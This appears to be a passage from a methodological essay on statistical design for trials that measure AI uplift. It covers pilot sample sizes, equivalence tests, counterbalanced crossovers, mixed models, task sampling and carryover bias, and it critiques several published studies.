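The reason is that people's times vary so much. Assume that the logarithm of time has a standard deviation of 0.6. If a typical person takes 40 minutes, this means that about two-thirds of people take between 22 and 73 minutes. (The times that Basha and colleagues recorded imply a slightly smaller figure, around 0.5.) The difference between the two averages then has a standard error, its typical variation by chance, of

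0.6 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 0.268.

With samples this small, a 95% interval extends 2.1 standard errors in each direction, which is 0.564 on the log scale, or a ratio of e^0.564 = 1.76. So even with identical averages, the data would fit one exercise taking 1.76 times as long as the other, for instance 70 minutes instead of 40. The mismatch that Basha and colleagues ended up with, a factor of about 1.55, is within that range.

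Success rates from a small pilot are no better as evidence that two tasks are equally difficult. If five out of ten people succeed on each task, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5 × 0.5/10 + 0.5 × 0.5/10) = 0.22, and the approximate 95% confidence interval is ±44 percentage points, so the true success rates could be 30% and 70%.

The table shows how slowly this improves with more people, still assuming that the two tasks produce identical results in the pilot and that half of all people succeed.

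| People per task | One task could take up to this many times as long | Possible difference in success rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.76 | ±44 points |
| 20 | 1.47 | ±31 points |
| 50 | 1.27 | ±20 points |
| 100 | 1.18 | ±14 points |

Having each pilot participant do both exercises helps for the same reason that a crossover does. If half the variance comes from stable differences between people (r = 0.5), ten people who do both exercises give a factor of 1.54, compared with 1.76 from twenty people who do one each. This is still not enough to call the exercises equally hard. Half the group should do the exercises in the opposite order, so that practice or tiredness isn't mistaken for a difference in difficulty.

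### Why "no significant difference" isn't evidence of equality

Many researchers check a pair by testing for a statistically significant difference, meaning one larger than chance alone would usually produce if the tasks were equal. Russell and colleagues checked each of their four pairs with a t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages, comparing the workload ratings that people gave the two versions without Copilot. They found no significant differences and concluded that the versions were of similar difficulty.

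That conclusion doesn't follow. Each version had only about ten people working on it without Copilot. With ten people on each side, a t-test will miss a true difference of 0.94 standard deviations about half the time. In the timing example above, that is the same factor of 1.76, so the test would be about as likely to miss a 70-minute exercise paired with a 40-minute one as to detect it. (The versions may well have been similar. The test just adds little to the impression that a reader gets from looking at them.)

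Treating a non-significant difference as evidence that two tasks are equally hard also favors small pilots. A pilot with four people will almost never find a significant difference, while one with four thousand will find one even if the tasks differ by only a minute or two. It would be strange to accept the first pair on so little evidence and reject the second over so small a difference.

Equivalence testing avoids this by requiring the researcher to show that the tasks are similar. The researcher first chooses a margin, which is the largest acceptable difference. The test assumes that the true difference is at least that large, and the data have to rule this out in both directions. In the usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), the researcher calculates a 90% interval for the difference and declares the tasks equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. The interval is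 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error. A small pilot gives a wide interval, so it fails the test instead of passing by default.

Long and colleagues ran tests of this kind on their two projects, using data from the main study. When they asked the 16 developers which project was harder, nine said the two were similar, four said the shopping app and three said the dating app. They also combined the developers' other survey answers into five scores from 1 to 7 and tested whether each score differed between the projects by less than one point. Four scores passed, but the interval for the fifth, on the effort of supervising the agents, was too wide to show either equivalence or a difference.

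Developers' ratings of how well they felt they could control and correct the agents, one of the four scores that passed, averaged 0.55 points lower for the shopping app. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.98 to −0.12, so it would have been significant in an ordinary test. The two results are compatible because the projects probably did differ on this score, but by less than the margin.

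The one-point margin seems generous, which makes this result less reassuring. The tool being tested raised ease-of-use ratings by 1.13 points, so two projects could have counted as equivalent even if they differed by almost that much. The equivalence tests also covered only survey answers. The main results included how many changes developers finished and how quickly, and four similar survey scores don't show that the projects were equal on those. Still, an equivalence test is better practice than a t-test, because readers can see the margin and disagree with it.

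For the two exercises, suppose the researcher wants to show that neither takes more than 1.25 times as long as the other. If they really are equal, the number of people needed per exercise for an 80% chance of passing is about

2 × 0.6² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / (ln 1.25)² = 124.

The 1.645 sets a 5% limit, on each side, on the risk of wrongly declaring the exercises equivalent. The 1.282 allows for chance differences between the averages of two equal exercises. With the assumed spread of times, a pilot with ten people per exercise cannot pass, because its 90% interval extends to a factor of 1.59 even if the averages are the same. The target of 124 people per exercise means 248 in total, or about 62 if each person does both exercises and r is 0.5. None of them can take part in the trial, because they have seen the exercises.

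The researcher would need about 190 people per exercise to show that the two success rates are within 15 percentage points of each other, assuming half of people succeed at each exercise.

Proving that AI helps equally on both exercises takes even more people than proving that the exercises are equally difficult. The researcher has to measure AI's effect on each exercise and compare the two effects, which takes four groups instead of two and twice as many people in each. For the same margin of 1.25, the trial needs about 248 people per group, or nearly a thousand altogether. The median uplift study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants in total. A team with a thousand volunteers would do better to run the trial with several pairs of exercises, which would also show how much AI's help varies between exercises.

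### What a small pilot is good for

Most teams therefore can't prove that their tasks are equally difficult, but they don't need to when estimating the average effect, because balanced assignment cancels moderate differences in difficulty. A small pilot is more useful for finding faults that balanced assignment can't fix. These faults are often large or affect many people, so a pilot with ten participants has a good chance of revealing them.

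A floor effect is one such fault. If 30% of people could do a task without AI, the chance that all ten pilot participants would fail is below 3%. A pilot with no successes is therefore good evidence that the task is very hard for this group, although it can't distinguish a 1% success rate from a 10% one. If people with AI can't do the task either, the task will add nothing to the estimated gain. Suppose AI raises the success rate on one task from 50% to 80%, but nobody succeeds on the other task in either condition. The trial will report an average gain of 15 percentage points, half the gain on the first task. The website exercise in the study by Basha and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Programs written with AI passed about 14% of the demanding tests, and those written without it passed about 7%.

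A team can sometimes avoid a floor effect by choosing tasks to suit each participant. *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language* asked applicants how experienced they were in each of the seven task categories. Each participant got the two most basic categories and the two others they knew best. This made people more likely to finish, but the study could reveal less about how the tool helps people with unfamiliar tasks.

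A ceiling effect is the opposite, where so many people do well that AI has no room to improve the result. In the study by White and colleagues, students averaged 3.22 out of 4 on the comprehension questions with AI and 3.23 without, and got full marks on about half of the pieces. The researchers rightly treated this as a lack of evidence for a benefit, not as evidence of no benefit. If a few pilot participants had got full marks, that would have been a reason to add harder questions. The main study by Long and colleagues also nearly reached a ceiling, with 14 of the 16 developers finishing all six changes with the new tool. But the researchers had also recorded changes completed per minute, which could still distinguish fast developers from slow ones.

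Pilot times help set the time limit. With a typical time of 40 minutes and the spread assumed above, a one-hour limit would stop about a quarter of people before they finished, and a two-hour limit would stop about 3%. The pilot should include some people with AI, because they may finish well before a limit that suits the control group. The Boston Consulting Group trial made the last of its 18 shoe questions very long so that nobody could finish early, and measured how long people took to reach it.

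Unclear instructions are probably the easiest fault to find. If one person in five misreads a task, a pilot with ten people has an 89% chance of including at least one who does. If only one in twenty misreads it, the chance is 40%. Watching people work and asking them afterwards what they thought they had to do can reveal misunderstandings that might otherwise look exactly like low ability in the results. Providing sample data and the correct output, as the Python study with 14 tasks did, also helps by letting participants check their own programs.

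The pilot should also look for leaks, or ways to get the answer without doing the task. A solution on a public website helps the control group, while one in the model's training data helps the AI group. Both kinds of leak were possible for Russell and colleagues, who took their reading questions, with slight changes, from published practice papers for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. White and colleagues reduced the risk by writing all their code from scratch. A team member should try to find the answers with the same tools the control group will have, and should also check whether the instructions for one task give away part of the other.

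Finally, the team should test whether the AI can do each task alone. This needs no volunteers, so the team can run each task fifty times even if it could recruit only ten people per task. The runs should use the same model as the trial and start from the instructions participants will see. If the AI succeeds nearly every time, the trial will mostly measure whether people paste the instructions into the tool and trust its output.

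Researchers often exclude tasks that the AI can complete alone. Basha and colleagues chose problems that AI tools could help with but "could not reliably solve end-to-end", and Russell and colleagues looked for tasks that Copilot couldn't finish with a single click, although it answered the reading questions easily. Excluding these tasks makes for a better study of how people work with AI, but it also removes the tasks on which AI saves the most time, so the measured uplift will be too low for ordinary work that includes them. In a trial of risky tasks, excluding them would be a mistake, because the team's most important finding may be that the AI can do such a task alone.

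## Assigning tasks and order, and estimating the effect

Two tasks of unequal difficulty can still give a correct average effect, provided that volunteers use AI equally often on each task and in each time slot. The simplest way to get this balance is full counterbalancing, which assigns a quarter of the volunteers to each of the four possible sequences.

The usual model splits a volunteer's time into parts:

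log(time) = person + task + period + condition + error.

The person term is the personal level, and the error term is the noise, both described earlier. The task term is how much longer one task takes than the other, the period term is the effect of practice or tiredness in the second slot, and the condition term is the effect of AI. On the log scale, each of these effects corresponds to a percentage change in time.

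### A worked example

In this example, a volunteer working without AI in the first slot would need 60 minutes for task A or 78 minutes for task B. Practice makes work in the second slot 10% faster, AI cuts the time by 20%, and both slots are long enough to finish either task. The table shows the results for each sequence, leaving out the error term.

| First slot | Second slot | Minutes with AI | Minutes without AI | Ratio |
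|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with AI | B without AI | 48.0 | 70.2 | 0.684 |
| A without AI | B with AI | 56.2 | 60.0 | 0.936 |
| B with AI | A without AI | 62.4 | 54.0 | 1.156 |
| B without AI | A with AI | 43.2 | 78.0 | 0.554 |

The geometric mean of the four ratios is exactly the true value of 0.80 (their product is 0.4096, and the fourth root of that is 0.8), although none of the ratios is close to 0.80 on its own. Someone who does A without AI and then B with it appears to save 6%, while someone who does B without AI and then A with it appears to save 45%. In another sequence, AI seems to slow the volunteer down.

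This works because the difficulty of task B makes AI look worse by a factor of 1.3 in the two sequences where AI goes with B, and better by the same factor in the other two. The effect of practice cancels in the same way. The estimate would still be 0.80 if task B took five hours, so the tasks don't need to match perfectly when the analysis uses log times.

The ratios have to be averaged on the log scale. The ordinary average of the four ratios is 0.83, which understates the saving. Dividing the average minutes with AI by the average minutes without it does give 0.80 here, but in a real trial the slowest people would dominate that figure.

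Two well-chosen sequences can be enough. If everyone does task A first, half with AI on task A and half with AI on task B, the ratios are 0.684 and 0.936, and their geometric mean is again 0.80. If everyone works without AI first, as in a hacking study by Meta, the result is 0.72, because participants always have more practice when they use AI. If everyone uses AI on task A, the result is 0.62, because they always use AI on the easier task.

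The other two sequences, which put task B first, are useful when AI might help more with one task than the other. If A always comes first, all the volunteers do B second, after half of them have used AI on A. A small effect on B could then mean that AI helps little with B, or that using AI on A made people better at doing B without it. With four sequences, half the volunteers do B first, before anything can carry over from A.

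### Keeping the groups equal

If forty volunteers each independently draw one of four sequences, groups of seven or thirteen are common. To avoid this, researchers can reshuffle the four sequences for every four volunteers, which puts exactly ten in each group. They can also keep separate lists for beginners and experienced programmers, so that each sequence gets a similar mix. Whoever enrols the volunteers shouldn't know which sequence comes next.

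People still drop out. Suppose four of the ten volunteers assigned to do B without AI and then A with AI never turn up. Averaging over the remaining 36 people gives a ratio of 0.83. Averaging within each sequence first, and then across the four sequences, brings it back to 0.80. This correction assumes AI would have helped the missing people about as much as it helped everyone else.

### Why success rates are different

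Suppose the outcome is success or failure, and AI raises the success rate from 50% to 70% on an easy task and from 2% to 4% on a hard one. In a fully counterbalanced trial, the average success rate is 37% with AI and 26% without it. The difference of 11 percentage points is the correct average effect for these two tasks, but it is far from the effect on either one, which is 20 points on the easy task and 2 points on the hard one.

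The ratio of the two averages has a different fault. The hard task barely affects it, because nearly all the successes come from the easy task. The ratio is 1.42, almost the same as for the easy task alone (1.4), although AI doubled the success rate on the hard task.

If a study measures completion time, AI can save the same percentage on a harder task, even though the task takes longer. Success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a task's difficulty limits how many percentage points AI can add, or is likely to add, and counterbalancing can't remove that limit.

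One remedy is to work with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. AI multiplies the odds by 2.33 on the easy task and by 2.04 on the hard task, so the two effects are similar on this scale. A logistic model, which replaces log time with the logarithm of the odds, would combine them into an odds ratio of about 2.2. Baayen's *Statistics in Psycholinguistics* recommends logistic models for binary outcomes such as errors. As with a risk ratio, the absolute gain depends on the starting success rate. An odds ratio of 2.2 raises a 50% success rate to 69%, and a 2% rate to about 4%.

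A statistical model cannot make up for a lack of successes. With forty volunteers, twenty attempt the hard task with AI and twenty without. There is a 30% chance that none of them succeeds, in which case the trial contains almost no information about the hard task. Readers could see this from the raw counts for each task.

When the outcome is a success rate, paired tasks don't have to match exactly in difficulty, but both rates need to be well away from 0% and 100%. For example, if AI multiplies the odds of success by 2.33 on two tasks with success rates of 40% and 60%, it adds 21 percentage points on the first and 18 on the second, so the average of about 19 describes both fairly well.

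### Paired differences and mixed models

The simplest analysis of times can be done in a spreadsheet. For each volunteer, the analyst subtracts the log of the time without AI from the log of the time with it, which cancels the person term. The analyst then averages these differences within each sequence, averages the four results, and exponentiates to get the ratio of time with AI to time without it.

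If, as in the pilot calculations, log times have a standard deviation of 0.6 and half the variance comes from stable differences between people, the standard error of the average difference with forty volunteers is 0.095. An estimated ratio of 0.80 would then have a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.97.

An ordinary paired t-test, which ignores the sequences, gives the same estimate if the groups are equal in size. But its interval is about 10% wider in this example because it treats the differences caused by task and period as noise. If one task took 1.55 times as long as the other, as in the study by Basha and colleagues, the interval would be about 25% wider. An unequal pair therefore reduces precision if the analysis leaves out the task.

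A mixed model does the same job more flexibly. The researcher fits

log(time) = person + a × AI + b × (task B) + c × (second slot) + error,

where each of the three variables is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. In the worked example, a is −0.223, and e to the power of −0.223 is 0.80. The model is "mixed" because it treats its terms in two ways. It estimates a, b and c as fixed numbers, but treats the people as a random sample from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies.

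When everyone has two results and the groups are equal in size, the mixed model gives the same estimate as the paired differences. The mixed model does better when some people have only one result, because a paired analysis has to drop them, while the mixed model can still compare them with other people, giving them less weight. It can also include other information, such as a volunteer's own forecast for each task. Researchers should report the correlation between people's two results with either method, since it determines how many fewer participants a crossover needs. Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues note in *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments* that few studies report it.

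The crossover loses much of its advantage when a researcher wants to estimate the effect of AI on one task alone. For task A, the researcher has to compare the twenty people who had AI with the twenty who didn't. These are different people, so the person term no longer cancels. The standard error doubles to 0.19, and the interval around 0.80 runs from 0.54 to 1.17. Forty people are enough to detect that AI helps on average across the pair, but usually too few to tell which task it helped with more.

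### Unfinished tasks

These calculations assume that everyone finishes. If the researcher instead stops everyone after 60 minutes, half of the participants without AI and about 65% of those with it finish task A in the first slot.

Leaving out the unfinished attempts gives a typical time of 34 minutes with AI and 37 without, a saving of 9% when the true figure is 20%. Counting each unfinished attempt as 60 minutes gives a saving of 12%, which is still too low.

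A better method is to record an unfinished attempt as "more than 60 minutes", which statisticians call a censored result. When fitting the model, the researcher uses the exact time for everyone who finished and the probability of exceeding 60 minutes for everyone who didn't. With enough data, this recovers the 20% if the log times follow the bell curve the model assumes. Nobody can check the part of the curve beyond the limit, so when many people run out of time, the share who finished is a safer main result.

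A volunteer who gives up after ten minutes needs a different rule, and is usually best counted as not having finished within the limit. Recording "more than 10 minutes" would treat them as an ordinary participant who happened to leave early, when they probably left because they were stuck. The researcher should fix these rules before seeing any results, because the choice can easily change the estimate by as much as it did here.

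### Two recent trials with four sequences

*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) used the full design with 60 computer science students in Italy and Denmark. Each student wrote two Java programs in 20-minute slots, one with ChatGPT and one without. One program chose a phone's internet connection and the other ran a shopping cart. The instructions were mostly diagrams, so that students couldn't simply paste them into the chat.

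The researchers had planned to measure time, the share of automatic tests passed, and a score that graders would give to the code. They had to abandon the first two because every student used the full 20 minutes and nobody's code compiled and ran successfully against the tests. Counterbalancing doesn't help when everyone gets the same result on an outcome. The graders' score was still usable because it gave credit for partly correct programs.

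The study's main hypotheses were about effort, not whether AI raised the score. Of ten physical measurements, only a brainwave ratio that rises with mental effort differed significantly in the full analysis, and it was 1.11 lower with AI. That figure applies only to the first slot, because the model allowed the effect of AI to differ between slots and used the first as its baseline. Adding the model's other terms gives an effect of about +0.2 in the second slot. The average over both slots, which is what a crossover normally estimates, is a reduction of about 0.5, less than half the published figure.

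The analysis has two other weaknesses. The model had no term for which program the student was writing. Burelli and colleagues justified treating the programs as equivalent partly because a t-test on workload ratings found no significant difference, which is weak evidence of equality. They also divided each session into hundreds of overlapping one-minute windows but gave the model only one term per person. A person's windows from one task are likely to resemble each other more than they resemble windows from that person's other task, so the model probably overstates the precision of the comparison between tasks. Averaging the windows for each person on each task would have avoided this.

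*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy et al., 2026) used the same four sequences to compare two versions of a tool in which AI explains a security scanner's warnings. Both versions used AI, so the trial measured the gain from a redesign, not uplift over working without AI. Each of the 24 participants had 15 minutes with each version to work through a set of five warnings, deciding whether each was real and suggesting a fix.

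The researchers balanced the two sets of warnings on type of weakness, code length and cyclomatic complexity, but participants still judged 41% of the warnings correctly in one set and 64% in the other. They judged 46% correctly with the old version of the tool and 53% with the new (p = 0.59), a much smaller difference. If everyone had used the new version on the easier set, it would have looked far better than it was.

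One participant used the tools in the wrong order, which left groups of six, seven, five and six. Participants therefore used each version with one set 13 times and with the other 11 times. Given the gap between the sets, this imbalance could shift the accuracy comparison by about two percentage points, which isn't negligible beside the seven-point difference between the versions. Including the set in the model corrects for the imbalance. When Johnson and colleagues did this for the quality of the suggested fixes, the odds ratio in favour of the new version moved only from 2.6 (interval 0.93 to 7.09) to 2.8.

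The bigger problem was that participants reached only 124 of the 240 possible decisions, and only one person got through all five warnings in both slots. The typical decision took 3.5 minutes, so five would not have fitted into a 15-minute slot. Decisions took 13% less time with the new version, but this could easily have been chance. The researchers rightly call the accuracy and time results uninformative, and don't claim that the versions are equally good.

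A smaller study in the same paper shows why the person term matters. Twenty people judged warnings with AI explanations and with an ordinary scanner. Those who started with the AI explanations got 52% right with them and 56% with the scanner. Those who started with the scanner got 24% right with it and 30% with the AI explanations. Johnson and colleagues conclude that order mattered more than the tool. But each group did about equally well with both tools, so a simpler explanation is that one group of ten happened to contain more capable people. Comparing each group with itself gives an average benefit of one percentage point from the AI explanations and five from practice.

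### How researchers usually analyse crossovers

Mistakes of this kind are common. Vegas, Apa and Juristo (2016), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, searched leading software engineering journals and conferences from 2012 to 2014 and found 124 experiments with human participants. Of these, 68 were crossovers, but only five of the 39 papers describing them called them crossovers. Vegas and colleagues think this matters because researchers who don't recognise the design tend to analyse it wrongly. They recommend stating the periods and sequences and using a model that includes them.

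Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) then checked whether researchers had followed this advice. They examined how 67 crossover experiments, all from papers that cited it, handled four threats: practice or tiredness, an order that favours one condition, differences between people, and carryover. Across the experiments, researchers had dealt properly with 29.5% of these threats and ignored 47% without comment. No analysis modelled all four, and only two modelled carryover. Papers that don't cite the advice probably handle these threats worse.

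Most of the published effects could still be right, because leaving out the period or the task mainly widens the interval if the sequences are balanced. Treating each person's two results as if they came from two people widens it more. In the example with forty volunteers, the interval would be 41% wider, equivalent to discarding half the participants. Carryover, however, can bias the estimated effect even in a balanced trial.

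Frattini and colleagues left the effect of the task material to future work. This is a large omission for a trial with a matched task pair, because the choice of tasks affects more than the width of the interval.

### Two tasks are a very small sample

The interval of 0.66 to 0.97 accounts for chance in who took part but not in which tasks the researcher picked. It is therefore valid only for claims about these two tasks, not about programming tasks in general.

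Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1973, when Herbert Clark named it in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Researchers would test people on a handful of words and then draw conclusions about the whole language, as if they had tested every word. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found the same habit in their own field, where experimenters use a few photographs to represent a whole group of people. They wrote that researchers seldom allowed for the choice of material in their analysis, despite many warnings.

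If the effect of AI varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2 in log time, and the typical ratio is 0.80, about two-thirds of tasks have ratios between 0.65 and 0.98. That standard deviation seems a reasonable guess because the two programs in the study by Basha and colleagues had ratios of 0.73 and 0.96, which would imply a standard deviation of 0.19, though the gap could also be chance.

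The variance of the estimate now has two parts:

2W/N + 0.2²/J,

where W is the variance within a person, N is the number of people and J is the number of tasks. Recruiting more people shrinks only the first part. The table gives the standard error, using the same W as before (0.18).

| Participants | Two tasks | Ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 400 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Unlimited | 0.14 | 0.06 |

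With two tasks, the standard error can't fall below 0.14, however many people take part. If the estimated ratio is 0.80, the interval runs from at least 0.61 to 1.06, so even a very large trial couldn't establish that AI helps with tasks of this kind. Forty people spread over ten tasks would give a more precise estimate than any number of people working on the same two.

Ignoring the choice of tasks also produces false discoveries. If AI makes no difference on average, but its effect varies between tasks with the same standard deviation of 0.2, a trial with two tasks and forty people would find a statistically significant effect about 26% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 400 people it would do so about 68% of the time, because a larger trial measures the peculiarities of the two tasks more accurately. These figures are in line with Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More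 on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, where the usual tests could exceed the intended error rate at least tenfold in extreme cases.

The statistical remedy is to let the effect of AI vary randomly between tasks in the mixed model, as it already lets people vary. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) covers such models and the sample sizes they need. But two tasks are far too few to estimate the variation between tasks. If the researcher didn't know the figure of 0.2 in advance, the 95% interval would have to extend almost 13 standard errors in each direction instead of about two.

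A trial with a single pair of tasks can have hundreds of participants and still provide little evidence about the effect on a third task. METR's first trial had the opposite problem, with 246 tasks but only 16 developers.

A trial can use more tasks without giving each volunteer more work. Forty people can each do two tasks from a pool of ten, so that four people attempt each task with AI and four without. The assignment is more complicated than with four sequences, but Massacci, Papotti and Paramitha have published an algorithm for building balanced designs with several factors. The team still has to check every task for floor effects and leaks. But counterbalancing already removes differences in difficulty from log times, so a team that wants to generalise should probably build ten roughly similar tasks instead of perfecting two.

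## When the first condition changes the second

Doing one exercise gives people some practice for the next. Counterbalancing cancels this effect if people gain as much practice with AI as without it. Carryover is an effect of the first period's condition that persists into the second. If carryover from working with AI differs from carryover from working without it, counterbalancing doesn't remove the difference.

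AI can affect later unaided work in several ways. It may teach a method that the person keeps, such as how to sort transactions by month. It may instead keep the person from learning a method, because the assistant dealt with errors that they would otherwise have had to understand. Or it may make working without AI feel intolerable, so that people who have just had it put in less effort, skip the hard parts or leave. (METR's developers were already withholding tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.)

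### How large the bias is

Let E be the true effect of AI on a test score, P the benefit of ordinary practice, C(AI) the carryover from working with AI, and C(no AI) the carryover from working without it. For people who have AI first, the score with AI minus the score without it is

E − P − C(AI),

because both practice and carryover raise the later, unaided score. For people who have AI second, it is

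E + P + C(no AI).

The crossover estimate is the average of the two:

E − [C(AI) − C(no AI)]/2.

The effect of practice cancels out, but half the difference in carryover remains. Reed (2011) derives the same result for two drugs in *Extension of Grizzle's Classic Crossover Design*. Because only the difference matters, even a lot of learning by AI users won't bias the trial if people working without AI learn just as much.

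Suppose AI adds 20 points to a score and working without it leaves no carryover. Leaving out practice, the trial gives these results:

| After losing AI, people | Gain if AI comes first | Gain if AI comes second | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep none of the gain | 20 | 20 | 20 (100% of the true effect) |
| keep half of it | 10 | 20 | 15 (75%) |
| keep all of it | 0 | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| do 10 points worse than if they had never had AI | 30 | 20 | 25 (125%) |

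The same applies to times on the log scale. If AI really cuts times by 20%, the estimated cut is 15% when people keep half the gain and 11% when they keep all of it.

In a trial of a risky task, retained knowledge makes the result falsely reassuring. Suppose 10% of novices can do a proxy task without AI and 30% can do it with AI, and those who start with AI do just as well on the second task without it. The no-AI success rate is then 10% for people who start without AI and 30% for people who start with it, or 20% on average. The measured gain is 10 percentage points instead of 20, and the risk ratio is 1.5 instead of 3. A company that restricts any model that at least doubles novices' success rate would therefore release this one, even though it triples the rate.

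When participants use the AI first, a crossover design counts what they learned from it as part of what they can do without AI. This error is more serious than its size indicates, because a lasting ability is arguably more dangerous than one that depends on the tool. Closing someone's account doesn't remove what they have already learned.

### What people keep after using AI

An experiment on learning to program shows carryover that would make uplift look too large. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks using Trio, and half could ask a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio, without AI.

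The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). The paper also gives it as 4.15 points out of 27, which would be 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although four people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did.

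Both groups worked on the same tasks, so the gap in their quiz scores reflects the difference between what people learned with AI and without it. This is close to the difference in carryover that biases a crossover, though Shen and Tamkin measured it in quiz scores rather than performance on another task. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill people would need in a second exercise without AI. A crossover with two Trio exercises would therefore probably overstate uplift.

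How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. The four who had it write all the code finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions about that code scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the seven may have been keener to learn.

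In the first pilot for this experiment, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so in the next pilot, after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. The problem could be worse in a crossover, because people who had used AI an hour earlier and knew it could do the work might be even more tempted. Their cheating would raise the no-AI results and hide some of the uplift.

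Losing AI can also make people less persistent. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants a series of fraction problems. One group had an AI assistant, preloaded with the solutions, for all but the last three problems. On those three, this group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while people who had never had the assistant solved 74% and skipped 11%.

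That comparison probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group, who could get answers from the assistant. A larger repeat used an unaided pretest to decide whom to exclude. The AI group then solved 71% of problems and the control group 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. A 6-point difference in carryover would make a crossover overstate uplift by 3 points. Participants also lost the assistant without warning, and their pay didn't depend on their answers, so people in a well-paid trial who knew what to expect might persist longer.

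An experiment with students found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it, with or without AI. Everyone then immediately took a test without AI, and those who had been allowed AI earlier scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later they still scored 3.9 points higher.

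The essay scores give a rough estimate of how much this would distort a crossover. Graders rated the essays of students who had AI 0.34 standard deviations higher than those of students who didn't. A week later, all the students wrote another essay on the same topic without AI, and those who had it the first time still scored 0.24 standard deviations higher. By the formula above, a crossover would have shown an effect of about 0.34 − 0.24/2 = 0.22, or 65% of the true effect.

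*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises a trial with about a thousand high-school students in which a crossover design would have erred in the other direction. Students did 48% better on practice problems with GPT-4, but 17% worse than the control group on a later exam without it. If the exam and the practice problems had been interchangeable, a crossover would have reported a gain of about 57% rather than 48%. Another group, which used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of solutions, did 127% better in practice, with no detectable harm on the exam.

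It is therefore hard to predict even the direction of the bias. Studies of workers disagree too. Contractor and Reyes cite one in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. I think explanations tend to leave people better off and finished answers worse off, but people mostly chose which to ask for.

The choice of tasks also affects how much carries over from the first condition to the second. The students wrote their second essay on the same topic as the first, so any fact they remembered was useful. Even exercises with different solutions can share a general method, such as how to break a problem into steps.

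### Why waiting doesn't solve the problem

Medical researchers deal with carryover by using a washout, a gap between periods that lets the first treatment wear off. In *CONSORT 2010 statement*, a set of reporting guidelines for crossover trials, Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019) quote a trial with a two-week washout, which was at least five half-lives of either drug. After five half-lives, about 3% of a drug remains in the body.

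We don't know how quickly knowledge fades, so a gap of a few weeks between conditions may not be enough. The students who had used AI kept about half of their advantage in test marks after a week. Harm can last as well. Fan describes a study in which students who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later. The closest medical comparison is a vaccine, which Li and colleagues say is unsuited to a crossover because it changes people permanently.

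A night's sleep would remove tiredness, and perhaps some of the annoyance at losing AI. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so their results don't show how long the loss of persistence lasts. But a gap of several months would create other problems, because some participants would drop out, many would use AI at home, and the AI company might replace the model.

Medical image-reading studies rely on a gap between sessions, and even reuse the same cases. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined a set of brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart. They had AI for half of the scans in the first session and for the other half in the second. This is reasonable because a radiologist sees many similar images in a month and is unlikely to remember one of them, especially if nobody has revealed the right answer.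 But a programmer who has spent an hour getting a program to work knows the answer and will probably remember how they found it. Even with images, the gap may be too short. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, which used a two-week gap, acknowledges that readers may have recognised some lesions.

### Why testing for carryover makes things worse

For decades, statisticians used a two-stage procedure that goes back to a 1965 paper by James Grizzle: they tested for carryover, then chose the analysis according to the result. To run the test, the researcher adds up each person's two results and compares the totals between people who had AI first and people who had it second. Everyone works once in each condition, so the effect of AI adds equally to both groups' totals, and a difference between them suggests unequal carryover. If the difference is significant, the researcher discards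 the second period and compares the groups' first-period results. If it isn't, the researcher uses the ordinary crossover estimate.

The test is too weak to detect carryover that matters. In the example with forty volunteers, AI cuts times by 20% and half the variance comes from stable differences between people. With the usual 10% risk of a false alarm, the test would detect carryover about 12% of the time if people kept half the gain, and about 18% of the time if they kept all of it. A non-significant result is therefore very little evidence that there is no carryover, just as it is very little evidence that two tasks are equally difficult.

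A significant result is often misleading too, because totals also differ when one group happens to contain more capable people. Comparing people with themselves would cancel that imbalance, but the two-stage procedure switches to comparing the two unequal groups with each other.

In the small study by Johnson and colleagues, one group of ten did far better than the other with both tools. A researcher could easily attribute the gap between the groups to carryover, discard the second period and report that AI explanations raised accuracy by 28 percentage points, from 24% to 52%, instead of by one point. Lasting benefits from the AI explanations are unlikely to have caused the gap, since the second group did badly even while using them.

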